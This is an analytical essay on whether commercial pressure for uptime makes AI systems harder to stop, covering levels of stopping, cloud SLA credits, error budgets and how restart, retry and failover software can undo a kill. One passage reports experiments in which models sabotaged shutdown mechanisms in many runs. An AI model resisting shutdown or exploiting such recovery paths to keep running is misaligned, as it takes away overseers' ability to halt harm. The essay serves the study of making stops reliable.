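# Commercial pressure for uptime and the ability to stop AI systems

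## What it means to stop an AI system, and what uptime measures

Companies that sell online services earn more when those services stay up, and a branch of engineering is devoted to keeping them up. The same incentive and engineering apply to AI services. Much thinking about AI safety and governance assumes that someone can turn off an AI system if it does something harmful. Whether the demand for uptime makes this harder is an open question, and answering it requires being clear about what counts as stopping a system and what uptime measures.

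Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service assistant on a model rented from an AI developer. At three in the morning, someone in the finance department phones the on-call engineer to say that the assistant is refunding orders nobody has complained about. The engineer checks the monitoring screens and sees that requests are succeeding, response times are normal and every server is up. According to *Being On-Call*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, an engineer on call for a user-facing system typically has about five minutes to be ready to work on it. The engineer can then let the refunds continue while looking for the cause, or switch something off.

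### Six levels of stopping

A *stop* is any deliberate act that ends an AI system's activity at some level, from a single request to a whole service. A *kill switch* is a mechanism prepared in advance to carry out a stop quickly. The *time to stop* runs from the decision to stop until the system's last action ends, which may be well after someone presses a button.

Different people hold the controls at different levels: the user who types to the assistant, the customer (here the retailer) that builds a product on a rented model, the cloud host whose machines run the software, the developer that trained the model, and a government that can give orders to the others.

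| Level | Who can usually act | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Request: one question or instruction | User, customer, developer | The conversation, and any action the assistant has already sent off |
| Session: one conversation | User, customer | Everyone else's sessions, and background jobs that this one started |
| Agent: a program that works through a task in steps, using tools | Customer, cloud host, sometimes the user | The model, other agents, queued jobs |
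| Feature: one ability, such as issuing refunds | Customer, developer | The rest of the assistant, which may find another route to the same result |
| Model: all use of one model | Developer, sometimes under government order | Other models, and the agent programs that were calling this one |
| Service: the whole product | Customer or developer, cloud host | Copies elsewhere, and everything the system has already done |

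In the refund case, the feature is probably the right level at which to stop the system. The engineer can withdraw the assistant's permission to issue refunds and leave it answering questions about deliveries. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, explains why this works. A language model only produces output, including requests for actions. A separate piece of conventional software holds the passwords and digital keys and carries out the actions, so revoking a key blocks the refunds whatever the model writes.

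Most of the problems are in the last column of the table. Perez examines six physical sites where someone could halt an agent (the model, the program's connections to its tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply) and finds that a halt at any one of them is partial. If the developer stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the customer cuts off one tool, the program may retry, substitute another tool or take a different route. Somebody can restart the program on another server. Cutting the power doesn't undo sent messages or completed payments, and it may corrupt the logs that would show what happened. Different firms ordinarily run the program and the model, so often no single party can halt the agent at every site. Retrying, substituting and restarting elsewhere are also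 standard techniques for keeping a service available.

Some products lack the finer controls. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of thirty commercial agents, found a documented way to pause or stop twenty of them. It found none for four that run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On business platforms, operators can sometimes only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. The survey relied on public material and did not test the products, so some may have stop controls that are not documented. But an engineer handling an overnight incident also depends on the documentation.

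Without fine-grained controls, a developer may have to stop a system for everyone when it only needs to stop it for some users. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. As Perez recounts, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

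### When "off" is not safe

After a level is chosen, someone must still decide what condition the system should be in once it stops. A stopped system is in a *safe state* if it does no further harm, which for many machines is not the same as having no power. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt in a safe state but does not define the term. Perez compares AI agents with three older technologies.

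An escalator is an easy machine to stop because the danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and people can still use it as stairs. Even so, a sudden halt can throw riders, so escalators slow gradually for ordinary stops. Someone also has to press the button. In February 2026, a man lay caught at the foot of an escalator at a station near Boston while riders passed a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes, and he later died.

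A chemical plant holds material that is hot, under pressure or halfway through a reaction, and an abrupt halt can release it. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. When a reading crosses a threshold, automatic systems move the plant toward a safe state that engineers have defined in advance. In a common design, the plant also moves toward that state if it loses power or signal.

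Halting a train changes what is safe for the trains behind it, so drivers, signalers and controllers have to coordinate. The train also has to stay halted, and switching off its locomotive does not ensure that. In July 2013 a freight train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town, killing forty-seven people.

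AI agents are Perez's fourth and hardest type, though he does not offer a simple ranking, since the plant and the railway are hard in different ways. An agent can combine all their difficulties. If the engineer kills the refund agent after it pays a customer but before it records the payment, it may pay again when someone restarts it. An agent may also resist being stopped. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, and a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations in which the comparable figure was about 16%. The high-rate experiments used contrived dilemmas, so they are better evidence that sabotage can happen than of how often it does.

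### What uptime measures

*Availability*, or uptime, is the fraction of time that a service is usable, or often the fraction of valid requests that succeed. Google's *Service Level Objectives* distinguishes two terms that people often confuse. A *service level objective* (SLO) is a target for some measure of service, such as 99.9% availability. A *service level agreement* (SLA) is a contract with users that attaches explicit consequences, such as a rebate, to meeting or missing the target. A company can face pressure to maintain uptime even without an SLA. Google Search has no SLA with the public, but an outage still damages the company's reputation and reduces its advertising revenue.

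An *error budget* is the amount of failure that an objective allows. In a 30-day month of 43,200 minutes, a 99.9% target allows 43.2 minutes of failure, and a 99.5% target allows 216 minutes, or 3.6 hours. Google's *Availability Table* gives a monthly allowance of 4.32 minutes for a 99.99% target, which is less than the five minutes an engineer typically has to get to a keyboard. People cannot meet that target by responding to alerts, so the software has to recover on its own.

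For the retailer, taking the whole assistant down for one hour would exceed the month's budget at 99.9% and use a little over a quarter of it at 99.5%. A narrower stop uses far less of the budget if the company counts requests instead of minutes. If 2% of requests concern refunds, switching refunds off would take 36 hours to use up the 99.9% budget, assuming each refused refund counts as a failure. Refusals may not count, because a common indicator is the share of requests that end in a server error, and a polite message saying that a colleague will handle the refund is not a server error. An uptime target measured this way strongly discourages stopping a whole service but hardly discourages stopping one feature, which gives companies some reason to build switches for individual features.

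The target also doesn't forbid stopping the system. Google calls it unrealistic and undesirable to insist on meeting objectives 100% of the time, and an engineer with 40 minutes of allowed downtime left could reasonably use 20 of them for a precautionary shutdown. If an ordinary outage used up the allowance the week before, the engineer has less room to do this, even though the refunds are just as wrong.

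### Reliable and still harmful

The mistaken refunds themselves use none of the error budget, because each one counts as a successful request. Google's chapter says that correctness, meaning whether the service returned the right answer, should be a concern for every system, but that Google's reliability engineers are usually not responsible for delivering it.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, distinguishes reliability from safety. She defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are events that cause unplanned and unacceptable loss. Neither property implies the other. For example, a chemical plant that makes its product on schedule while leaking toxins is reliable but unsafe.

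Her example of the Mars Polar Lander shows how a system can fail even when every part works. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, which was expected. The software registered the signals as a landing and shut down the engines, as its specification required. This stop was carried out reliably but at the wrong moment, and the lander crashed. More reliable legs or software would not have helped, since neither had failed.

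Leveson also argues that safety and reliability sometimes conflict. In one of her cases, which is very close to the engineer's, designers may have to choose between retreating to a fail-safe state and continuing to pursue the system's objectives at a higher risk of an accident. Organizations face the same choice. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that most organizations have a mission other than safety, so employees can do their jobs very reliably and compromise safety in the process. These examples don't show that safety and reliability normally conflict, and Leveson asks engineers to look for ways to improve safety without reducing reliability.

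Some reliability engineers have come to agree with Leveson. Tim Falzone and Benjamin Treynor Sloss of Google wrote in a December 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association, that error budgets had suited products that were largely stateless web services, which keep no record between requests. Google's products now carry the risk of losses that must never occur, so the error budget for those losses is zero. The company has adopted Leveson's methods for analyzing them. An AI agent that moves money seems to carry the same kind of risk.

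### The claim and its rival

*Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes an early form of the argument that uptime makes AI hard to stop. It observes that software engineers treat any single point of failure as a serious design flaw, and plan to keep a system running even if someone pulls the power supply on some of the machines. The post adds that once people depend on a system, removing it would harm them, so they have a reason to resist.

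Testing the claim requires comparing how companies carry out stops at the same level. If the claim is right, a company that earns more from uptime, or has built more automatic recovery, will decide later to stop, take longer to finish stopping, or leave more activity running afterwards. It will also be more willing to let requests through when a safety check is broken. If such companies stop their systems as fast and as completely as others do, the claim is wrong.

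The rival claim is that reliability engineering supplies the best tools for stopping a system, so the companies most practiced at uptime should stop fastest and most precisely. This claim has a fair amount of support. *Tenets of SRE* (Treynor Sloss, 2017) lists monitoring, change management and emergency response alongside availability among a reliability team's duties, and the retailer has somebody awake at three in the morning only because it cares about outages. Google has also taken Chubby, an internal service that its other systems rely on, offline on purpose. Chubby ran so far above its availability target that users began to assume it would never fail, so Google introduced planned outages to discourage that assumption. But the case also supports the opposing view, since unusually good uptime had created the dependence.

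The forum post's point about redundancy is weaker when one company controls the whole deployment. Spare machines can keep a system running when someone unplugs machines one at a time, but they don't stop an operator who can instruct every copy to shut down, and the automation that restarts copies can usually send that instruction too. The point is stronger when control is divided, and it may hold for outsiders such as a cloud host or a government trying to halt an agent whose program, model and tools belong to different firms.

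Perez found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, but that count alone does not support the claim that commercial pressure for uptime makes AI systems harder to stop. A system can keep running because nobody noticed the harm, because nobody had the authority to act, or because the model worked around its own shutdown. An incident supports that claim only if whatever delayed or prevented the stop was there to maintain uptime.

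## What contracts and outages make a stop cost

If the retailer's engineer turns off the whole assistant, the retailer is hurt most, because its customers get no answers until someone turns it back on. If the developer or the cloud host turns off the underlying model, every company that builds on it loses service at once, and some of those companies have contracts that entitle them to money back. This part of the cost is the easiest to check, because the large cloud companies publish their contracts.

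### What the providers promise

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out AI models through their clouds. The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (AWS, 2023) covers Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service offering models from several developers. The *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, which Google last changed in June 2026, covers Google's own Gemini models. Microsoft (2025) covers the models it sells through Azure AI Foundry in a hundred-page general agreement for its online services. A provider that misses its monthly uptime target owes the customer a credit, which is a percentage of the bill for that service and is normally deducted from later bills.

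| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly promise | 99.9% | 99.5%, or 95% for some models | 99.9% |
| How the provider counts | Share of requests that fail, averaged over five-minute intervals | Minutes in which over 5% of requests fail, if at least five come in a row | Share of requests that fail, averaged over minutes |
| Smallest credit | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Largest credit | 100%, below 95% uptime | 50%, below 95% uptime | 25%, below 99% uptime |
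| Credit for a full stop of one hour | 10% | None | 10% |
| Credit for a full stop of three days | 100% | 50% | 25% |

The last two rows are worked examples for a 30-day month in which nothing else goes wrong and every failed request counts as an error.

The same fault can produce very different credits. If 4% of requests failed, evenly, for a whole month, AWS and Microsoft would measure 96% uptime and owe a quarter of the bill. Google would measure no downtime, because the failure rate never passed 5%. Microsoft's *How to read a service-level agreement (SLA)* warns customers that when downtime is defined narrowly, a service can have problems that affect users without breaching the agreement.

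The type of error matters too. Web services answer each request with a three-digit code, and codes in the 500s mean the fault is with the server. AWS counts only a "500 error code", so on a literal reading the 503 that an overloaded server typically returns would not count. This may explain why AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) gives a target of only 99.5% for capacity that customers reserve in advance at a fixed price, lower than the 99.9% in the general agreement.

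AWS and Microsoft also count any interval without requests as error-free. A customer who switches to another provider during an outage therefore stops accumulating downtime with the original provider.

Developers that sell directly to customers promise less. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* offers a 99.9% uptime SLA to enterprises that buy capacity in advance. The smallest purchase for GPT-5.5 is $750 a day for thirty days, or $22,500. The standard business agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025 contains no uptime promise. OpenAI's help page *Is there an SLA for latency guarantees on the various engines?* says the company "will be publishing SLAs". OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says some enterprise agreements also give credits for slow responses, but GPT-6 Astra has no such guarantee in that mode.

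Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes the default service as "best-effort". Anthropic no longer sells its Priority Tier, which had a 99.5% uptime target, and the remaining commitments exclude newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Large customers may negotiate their own terms. An ordinary customer who buys access to the newest Claude models directly from Anthropic seems to have no uptime promise to enforce.

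### Whether a safety stop counts as downtime

A provider that cuts off one customer for misuse owes nothing under any of these agreements. AWS excludes suspensions that its customer agreement allows, Google excludes errors that result from abuse, and Microsoft excludes errors that result from its throttling of suspected abuse. OpenAI may suspend a customer, without notice if necessary, to prevent a "Security Emergency". The term covers any use by the customer or its users that could reasonably result in a credible risk of harm or in liability to a third party. This definition is broad enough to include the refund assistant. OpenAI agrees to make reasonable efforts to keep such a suspension narrow.

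A government-ordered stop is probably exempt as well. Microsoft lists government action among the causes outside its control, and OpenAI's agreement has a similar clause. AWS and Google exclude causes beyond their reasonable control without mentioning governments.

None of the three cloud agreements has an exclusion for a provider that decides for itself to stop a model for everyone as a precaution. Microsoft exempts scheduled downtime, but only for maintenance and upgrades, and with five days' notice. AWS exempts failures from software that leaves a model "inoperable", but that describes a malfunction rather than a deliberate stop.

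Whether the stop counts as downtime may therefore depend on how the provider carries it out. If the provider keeps offering the model and lets requests fail with server errors, the stop counts. If it removes the model and answers each request with a 404 ("not found") error, the requests wouldn't count as failures under AWS's formula or Google's. AWS also measures availability only for models that are "available on Amazon Bedrock", so a withdrawn model may drop out of the calculation. A customer could dispute this reading, but a provider that wanted to withdraw a dangerous model without paying credits could probably find a way. If the model keeps running but refuses a request, the refusal normally counts as a success.

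Anthropic's commercial terms protect the company more directly, by disclaiming liability for any losses, including lost profits, that a customer suffers because of a "Service Suspension". This wording is from a copy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service.

The agreements are also neutral about stops by customers. Microsoft excludes downtime caused by operations the customer starts from the calculation, and it lists "stop" as one of those operations. The retailer therefore gets no credit for turning off its own deployment, and Microsoft has no contractual reason to make that difficult.

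### How much downtime AI services already have

AI services have had far more downtime than a few precautionary stops would add. Uptime Institute, a data center research firm, reports in *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) that Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude, was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026. That is roughly 20 hours of disruption, and the firm calls this level of availability substandard for enterprise services. Anthropic (2026) reported on its status page that API availability was 99.17% on June 10 and 99.46% on August 26, the latter equal to about 11.7 hours of disruption in 90 days. Over the same summer, the availability of its chat service, claude.ai, rose from 98.82% to 99.36%.

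OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% uptime for its APIs and 99.91% for ChatGPT between December 2025 and March 2026. These figures don't allow a fair ranking of the two companies because the periods differ and OpenAI averages across all its models and customer tiers, so losing one model might barely lower the average.

Later evidence is less complete. In mid-November Anthropic listed incidents without percentages, including one on November 13 that affected the chat service, the API and its coding tool for about two and a half hours. Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) tracks the share of hours in which Anthropic had an incident of any severity open. That share fell from 51% in June to 1% in September. In Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026), the same measure fell from 54% in June to 1% in August, then rose to 10% in October. This measure differs from downtime because a minor fault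 that stays open for a week counts for the whole week. It also makes a company that announces its faults readily look worse.

Long incidents don't necessarily lead to large credits. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), requests to OpenAI's models on Azure failed intermittently in several regions for almost seven and a half hours on May 29. Under Microsoft's formula, a customer with no other errors that month would get a 10% credit only if at least about a tenth of its requests failed during the incident, and a 25% credit only if nearly all of them did. In February, a faulty change to a safety filter raised error rates on Google's Gemini models for 1 hour and 58 minutes, according to a Google report that Pingoru (2026) reposted. Google's 99.5% target allows 3.6 hours of downtime a month, so that incident alone would not have breached it even if every request had failed.

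An hour-long precautionary stop would add less than a tenth to the disruption Claude API users had over the summer. At a company with 99.99% uptime, which allows 13 minutes of failure in 90 days, the same stop would be more than four times the usual disruption. If people are reluctant to spoil a good record, the most reliable companies should feel more pressure not to stop.

Stopping a single model may not affect a company's published uptime at all. The government-ordered withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June fell within the 90 days to August 26 and lasted about a fifth of them. If Anthropic had counted it as a full outage of the API, its published uptime for the period could not have been higher than about 80%. It was 99.46%, so Anthropic had little reason to resist the withdrawal to protect that figure.

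### Costs outside the contract

Service credits are often trivial for the customer. Microsoft, for example, states that it gives no credit for lost revenue or operational costs. But a credit can be much larger than the income the provider loses during the stop. If a customer pays AWS $100,000 a month, an hour without service costs AWS about $139 in usage charges, but the credit is $10,000. If every customer in a region claimed, AWS would give up a tenth of the month's income there for a one-hour stop.

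The credits also rise in steps. In an otherwise perfect month, a full stop of 43 minutes costs AWS nothing, and a stop of 44 minutes costs it the 10% credit. The credit then stays the same until the stop has lasted 7.2 hours. A provider that considered only its contract would hurry to restore service within 43 minutes but, if it missed that limit, would have no reason to hurry for the next six hours.

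Many customers probably don't claim credits. AWS requires them to submit logs and list every five-minute interval with errors, and Google Cloud customers lose the right to a credit if they don't ask for it within thirty days.

Anthropic's behavior is rough evidence that most of the pressure to avoid outages comes from something other than SLA credits. The company promises its ordinary customers no particular uptime, yet it still appears to treat outages as urgent. When errors spread across several models on the night of August 23, Anthropic posted five updates between 10:06 p.m. and 1:30 a.m. Pacific time while its engineers worked on a fix.

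A stop may cost the provider income, depending on how customers pay. A provider that charges by usage earns nothing from a model while it is stopped. One that sells capacity in advance, as OpenAI does with Scale Tier, already has the money, although an unhappy customer may not buy again.

Losing customers may matter more, but the evidence is thin. The Uptime Institute forecasts that reliability could become a critical factor in choosing an AI provider and that poor reliability may slow adoption. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) describes users on Reddit complaining of outages and building their products to work around them. Neither source counts customers who left. The Next Web article does show that a deliberate stop hurt Anthropic's reputation. It treats the June withdrawal of models that had not broken down and an ordinary technical fault ten days later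 as parts of one story about instability.

A stop can also delay a company's own software releases. Google's *Error Budget Policy* (2018), published as an example for other companies to adapt, covers services that have used more than their error budget over the previous four weeks. Developers of such a service must halt all changes and releases, except urgent fixes and security fixes, until it is back within its target. A 99.9% target allows about 40 minutes of failure in four weeks. A full precautionary stop of one hour would exceed that, and because the hour stays in the calculation for four weeks, the team could lose a month of releases. A team that wants to launch a feature the next week would therefore have a strong reason to hope that the alarm is false. The policy makes exceptions for cases such as a company-wide network failure, but not for a deliberate safety stop.

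The same policy shows that reliability engineers can agree to a stop in advance. It halts new software releases when a measurement crosses a set threshold, without anyone having to argue for the halt. At an AI company, this could delay the launch of a risky model, but it wouldn't stop a harmful model already in use, because a release freeze leaves the current version running. A company could remove the penalty for safety stops by not counting them against the error budget.

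### When a stop is worth its cost

All these costs matter because whoever decides whether to stop a system rarely knows if the alarm is real. Let *p* be the probability that it is real, *H* the harm that a stop would then avoid, and *C* the cost of the stop, which the operator pays whether or not the alarm is real. Carrying on causes harm of *p* × *H* on average, and stopping costs *C*, so stopping is the better choice when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

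Suppose a stop costs $200,000 and would avoid $10 million of harm if the alarm is real. The threshold for stopping is a 2% chance that the alarm is real, so the operator should stop the system even if the alarm is very probably false. If the operator would bear only a tenth of the harm, and users or strangers the rest, its own loss would be $1 million and its threshold would rise to 20%. If the alarm has a 10% chance of being real, the expected harm is $1 million, five times the cost of the stop, but the operator's share is $100,000, half the cost of the stop. An operator that considers only its own losses will therefore keep the system running.

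A share of about a tenth is realistic for some contracts. OpenAI limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A retailer that pays $100,000 a month could recover at most $1.2 million of a $10 million loss, which would put OpenAI's threshold at about 17%. The retailer also agrees to cover third-party claims arising from its own application. But the limit doesn't apply to gross negligence, and a company that ignores a credible alarm might lose its protection. Injured people who never signed the agreement may also be able to sue.

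The operator may also bear only part of the cost of stopping, which counteracts the effect of bearing only part of the harm. If a stop costs the operator $200,000 and its customers another $800,000, the total is $1 million, and the right threshold for everyone together is 10%. The operator's own threshold is still 20%, but the gap has narrowed from tenfold to twofold. If customers would lose $1.8 million, the two thresholds are equal, and above that the operator would be too willing to stop. So even when others bear most of the harm, a company will stop too late only if it bears a smaller share of the harm than of the cost of stopping.

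The level of the stop can matter more than either. If refunds are again 2% of requests and the cost falls in proportion, switching off only refunds costs $4,000. If that avoids the same harm, the threshold drops from 2% to 0.04%, and an operator that bears a tenth of the harm should act at 0.4%.

### How the threshold can drift

At a 2% threshold, on average 49 of every 50 stops made at that level of evidence will be unnecessary. The rule still breaks even, because fifty stops cost $10 million and on average avoid one loss of that size. But managers see 49 stops that cost money and prevented nothing, and they will be tempted to ask for stronger evidence next time. If they then ignore ten alarms that each have a 2% chance of being real, there is an 82% chance that nothing bad happens, and the stricter standard will seem to have been right.

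Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described this kind of change in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organization's way of working as a point that moves around inside three boundaries, beyond which the organization fails financially, the workload becomes unacceptable to staff, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to keep the workload down. Together these pressures tend to move the organization toward the safety boundary unless something counteracts them. People often can't tell how close they are to it. In a system with several layers of protection, someone who skips a check usually sees no ill effect because the other layers still work, but the real margin depends on what everyone else has skipped.

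Rasmussen based the model on investigations of major accidents, including the 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open while its operator was pressing crews to sail promptly. Kim Vicente and Klaus Christoffersen tested the model in *The Walkerton E. coli Outbreak* (2006). Contaminated drinking water had killed seven people in the Ontario town of Walkerton in 2000, after years of lax practice by the local operators and budget cuts at the provincial ministry that oversaw them. Vicente and Christoffersen found that the events fitted Rasmussen's predictions well.

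These cases are reasonable evidence that cost pressure can erode safety margins. They are weak evidence of how often it does, because researchers chose them after something had gone wrong, and organizations that stayed safe under the same pressure don't have inquiries. They also don't show that AI companies are drifting in this way. Testing that would require a company's record of alarms over several years, including the ones it ignored, to see whether the company came to require stronger evidence before a stop.

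## Retries, restarts and failover: when software treats a stop as a fault

An operator that decides stopping a system is worth the downtime still has to keep it stopped. Much of the software that keeps services available detects when something has ended and restarts it. This software may also restart a program that someone killed on purpose, because that can look exactly like a crash.

Suppose the retailer's assistant passes complaints to a refund agent, which checks each order and pays the customer. A supervisor keeps the agent's program running, a queue holds its pending jobs, a workflow engine saves its progress, and a gateway connects it to AI models at several providers. A real service might use only some of these parts. The engineer could withdraw the agent's permission to issue refunds, but in the rush kills the program instead.

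### The program restarts

On a single Linux server, the supervisor that starts and monitors background programs is usually systemd. By default it restarts nothing, but its manual recommends the "on-failure" setting to make long-running services more reliable. When a program ends, systemd receives an exit code or the signal that ended it. Under "on-failure", systemd treats a forced kill as a failure and restarts the program after a tenth of a second. It treats the ordinary termination signal as a clean exit, so the program stays down under "on-failure" but restarts under another setting, "always". Whether a program stays down after an engineer kills it therefore depends on which signal the engineer sent and on a setting that someone else probably chose. If the engineer stops the service through systemd, it stays off under either setting.

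Companies that run programs across many servers often use Kubernetes, which runs each program in a container. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, it restarts a container by default after any exit, even a successful one, and this is the only policy allowed for a Deployment, the usual way to run a continuous service. So if a developer writes an agent that shuts itself down when it detects a problem, Kubernetes will start it again.

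Kubernetes restarts a program immediately the first time it ends. If the program keeps ending, Kubernetes waits 10 seconds before the next restart, then 20, then 40, up to five minutes, but it resets this delay once the program has run for ten minutes without trouble. So if someone stops an agent that has been issuing wrong refunds for an hour without crashing, Kubernetes restarts it immediately.

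Kubernetes treats a stop as a fault because it repeatedly compares what is running with a stored *desired state*, a description of what should be running. Killing a program or switching off its server doesn't change the desired state. If the server is switched off, Kubernetes will normally create a near-identical replacement for the program on another server.

### The job comes back

The refund the agent was working on also returns. When a program takes a job from SQS, Amazon's queueing service, the queue hides the job from other programs but doesn't remove it. The program must delete the job when it finishes. AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout* explains that if the job isn't deleted within the timeout, 30 seconds by default, it becomes visible again and any program can take it. The queue has no information about why the job wasn't deleted, so it handles a deliberate kill the same way as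 a crash or a broken connection.

A workflow engine goes further by recording each step an agent completes, so the agent can continue from where it was when it crashed. Temporal, one such engine, calls this "durable execution", which its *Failures and error handling* describes as a guarantee that an application runs to completion despite crashes. Temporal's *Durable AI* lists connections to agent toolkits from OpenAI, Google and others. Restate, another engine, also lets agents resume after a crash.

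In Google's tutorial *Durable AI agent with Gemini and Temporal*, developers kill an agent's program to test recovery. The agent looks up weather alerts, then waits on a ten-second timer. The developer kills the program during the wait and restarts it. Temporal supplies the saved results of the earlier steps, the timer resumes, and the agent delivers its answer. The test succeeds, but if the developer had killed the program to stop the agent, the restart would have limited the effect to a short delay.

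A crude kill can also cause the double payments mentioned earlier, because the engine repeats any action that a program completed but didn't report, as Temporal's *Error handling* warns. If the engineer kills 100 workers after they issue refunds but before they report doing so, up to 100 customers may receive a second refund. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the payment system detect and ignore repeated requests.

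The label may not prevent a duplicate refund when an AI agent runs on a plain queue. A new worker starts the whole job again, and the model may produce a different amount the second time, which makes the request look like a new refund. An engine that has saved the model's first output reuses that output instead of running the model again, so in this case the more elaborate recovery software makes an abrupt stop safer.

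### Blocked actions that wait

Suppose the engineer takes the better step of revoking the key that the agent uses to issue refunds. Payments stop, but refunds in progress may stay pending. By default, Temporal retries a failed step without limit, waiting one second before the first retry and doubling the wait each time, up to 100 seconds. It retries each pending refund all night, and every attempt fails. When the finance department restores the key at nine the next morning to handle genuine complaints, the pending refunds go through within about two minutes, and the agent continues "as if the failure never occurred".

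Developers can prevent this by limiting the retries or by marking a refused permission as an error that the engine must not retry. Google's tutorial sets such a rule for calls to the model, so Temporal retries after timeouts, rate limits and server errors but gives up at once on most other errors. By default, Temporal sets no limit on retries of the agent's tools, which carry out actions such as refunds.

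Monitoring can also lead someone to undo the stop. Temporal's *Error Handling & Retry Patterns* recommends alerts that reveal persistent failures before they breach an SLA. That is sensible for an outage, but an engineer on the next shift who receives the alert and hasn't heard about the stop may mistake it for a fault and restore the key.

### The call goes to another provider

The company that hosts the model could also try to stop the agent by refusing its calls. OpenRouter, a gateway that sells access to many models, would treat some refusals as an outage. By default, if one host returns a server error or a "too many requests" error, OpenRouter tries another company that hosts the same model. It switches to a different model only if the customer has supplied a list of substitutes. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes similar software that a company can run itself. Once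 the operator has set up a fallback, the software uses it for any error that persists after retries, and logs which model the customer asked for and which one answered.

The error code matters here, as it does for service credits. OpenRouter tries another host after a server error but returns a "malformed request" error to the customer. A host that wants its refusal to hold therefore has to avoid codes that trigger a retry elsewhere, and even then the customer can switch hosts manually. A developer can prevent this by withdrawing the model from every host, unless it has published the model's weights for anyone to download.

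A gateway can make stopping easier for the retailer. If every model call passes through it, the retailer can cut off all its agents in one place, whichever providers they use.

### Commands that last

Each of these tools can make a stop last, but only if the command reaches the component that holds the record of what should happen next.

| Component | Command that lasts | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
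| systemd | Stop the service through systemd, and disable it if it starts at boot | Copies on other servers |
| Kubernetes | Set the desired number of copies to zero | The program's last requests, for up to 30 seconds by default |
| SQS | Delete the waiting jobs | Jobs that workers have already taken, and whatever creates new ones |
| Temporal | Cancel or terminate the workflow | Steps already running, and some sub-agents |
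| OpenRouter | Turn off provider fallback and supply no substitute models | Calls that don't go through OpenRouter |

Even a deleted job occasionally returns, because SQS keeps copies on several servers. AWS's *Amazon SQS at-least-once delivery* warns that a copy can survive if its server is unavailable when the job is deleted.

Stopping a workflow in Temporal can leave some of its steps running. Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* describes two commands that permanently close a workflow and record who gave the order and why. Cancellation sends the program a request to stop and lets it clean up, for example by reversing a half-finished order. Termination closes the workflow at once, with no cleanup. Cancellation reaches a running step only if that step sends heartbeats, which are regular signals that it is still working. A step without them runs to its end. According to an answer in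 the Temporal forum thread *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?*, the server doesn't notify the workers running the steps after a termination, so steps in progress also continue.

Operators can also act on a single step, but Temporal's *Activity Operations* warns that a successful response means "the request was accepted, not that the Activity stopped". If the engineer pauses a step, the evidence of the pause disappears when the step completes, so an investigator could be unable to work out what happened that night.

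A pause gives an engineer who is unsure whether an alarm is real only limited control. Temporal's *Workflow Pause* shows that running steps continue during a pause, and Temporal has no indicator that they have all ended. Each pause covers one workflow, so with 2,000 refunds in progress the engineer needs 2,000 pauses, presumably from a script. A cancellation sent during a pause takes effect only when someone lifts the pause, although a termination works immediately. Hatchet's *Pausing Workflows* documents similar behavior in another engine, where new jobs may collect in a queue during a pause and start when it ends.

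### What outlives the program

The program's credentials remain valid after it ends. In Google's tutorial, only the worker program holds the key to the model. Killing the worker removes the copy in memory, but the restarted worker reads the same key from a file. Any other program with a copy of the key can also keep using it.

Scheduled jobs are stored separately from the agent that created them, so they start on time even if that agent is no longer running. During a Temporal pause, schedules keep running and timers keep counting down.

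When an agent stops, a setting can determine whether the sub-agents it started to handle parts of its task also stop. In Temporal, this setting is the *Parent Close Policy*, if the agent runs as a workflow and its sub-agents run as child workflows. By default, Temporal terminates the children when the parent closes. A developer can choose "Abandon" for a child that should finish its work independently, and that child keeps running even if the parent is terminated.

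None of these commands can stop requests that the agent has already sent to outside services. Some of those requests are harmless. For example, OpenRouter notes that when a customer cancels a model's response partway through, several hosts, including Amazon Bedrock and Google, keep generating it and charge for it, though nobody receives the rest of the text. But once a payment company has accepted a refund request, the money is on its way to the customer.

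This recovery software is a modest obstacle for the retailer, which can give each component the lasting command once it knows where the records are. Stopping the agent is harder for outsiders. The host can switch off the servers and the model's developer can refuse calls, but neither can normally edit the retailer's queue or cancel its workflows, so they can mostly only cause events that the retailer's software treats as faults. A host that also runs the queue could suspend the retailer's whole account. That stop would last, but it would also shut down much more than the refund agent.

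The documentation establishes what the tools do by default. It gives no indication of how often these defaults have defeated a real stop.

### Counting the time to stop

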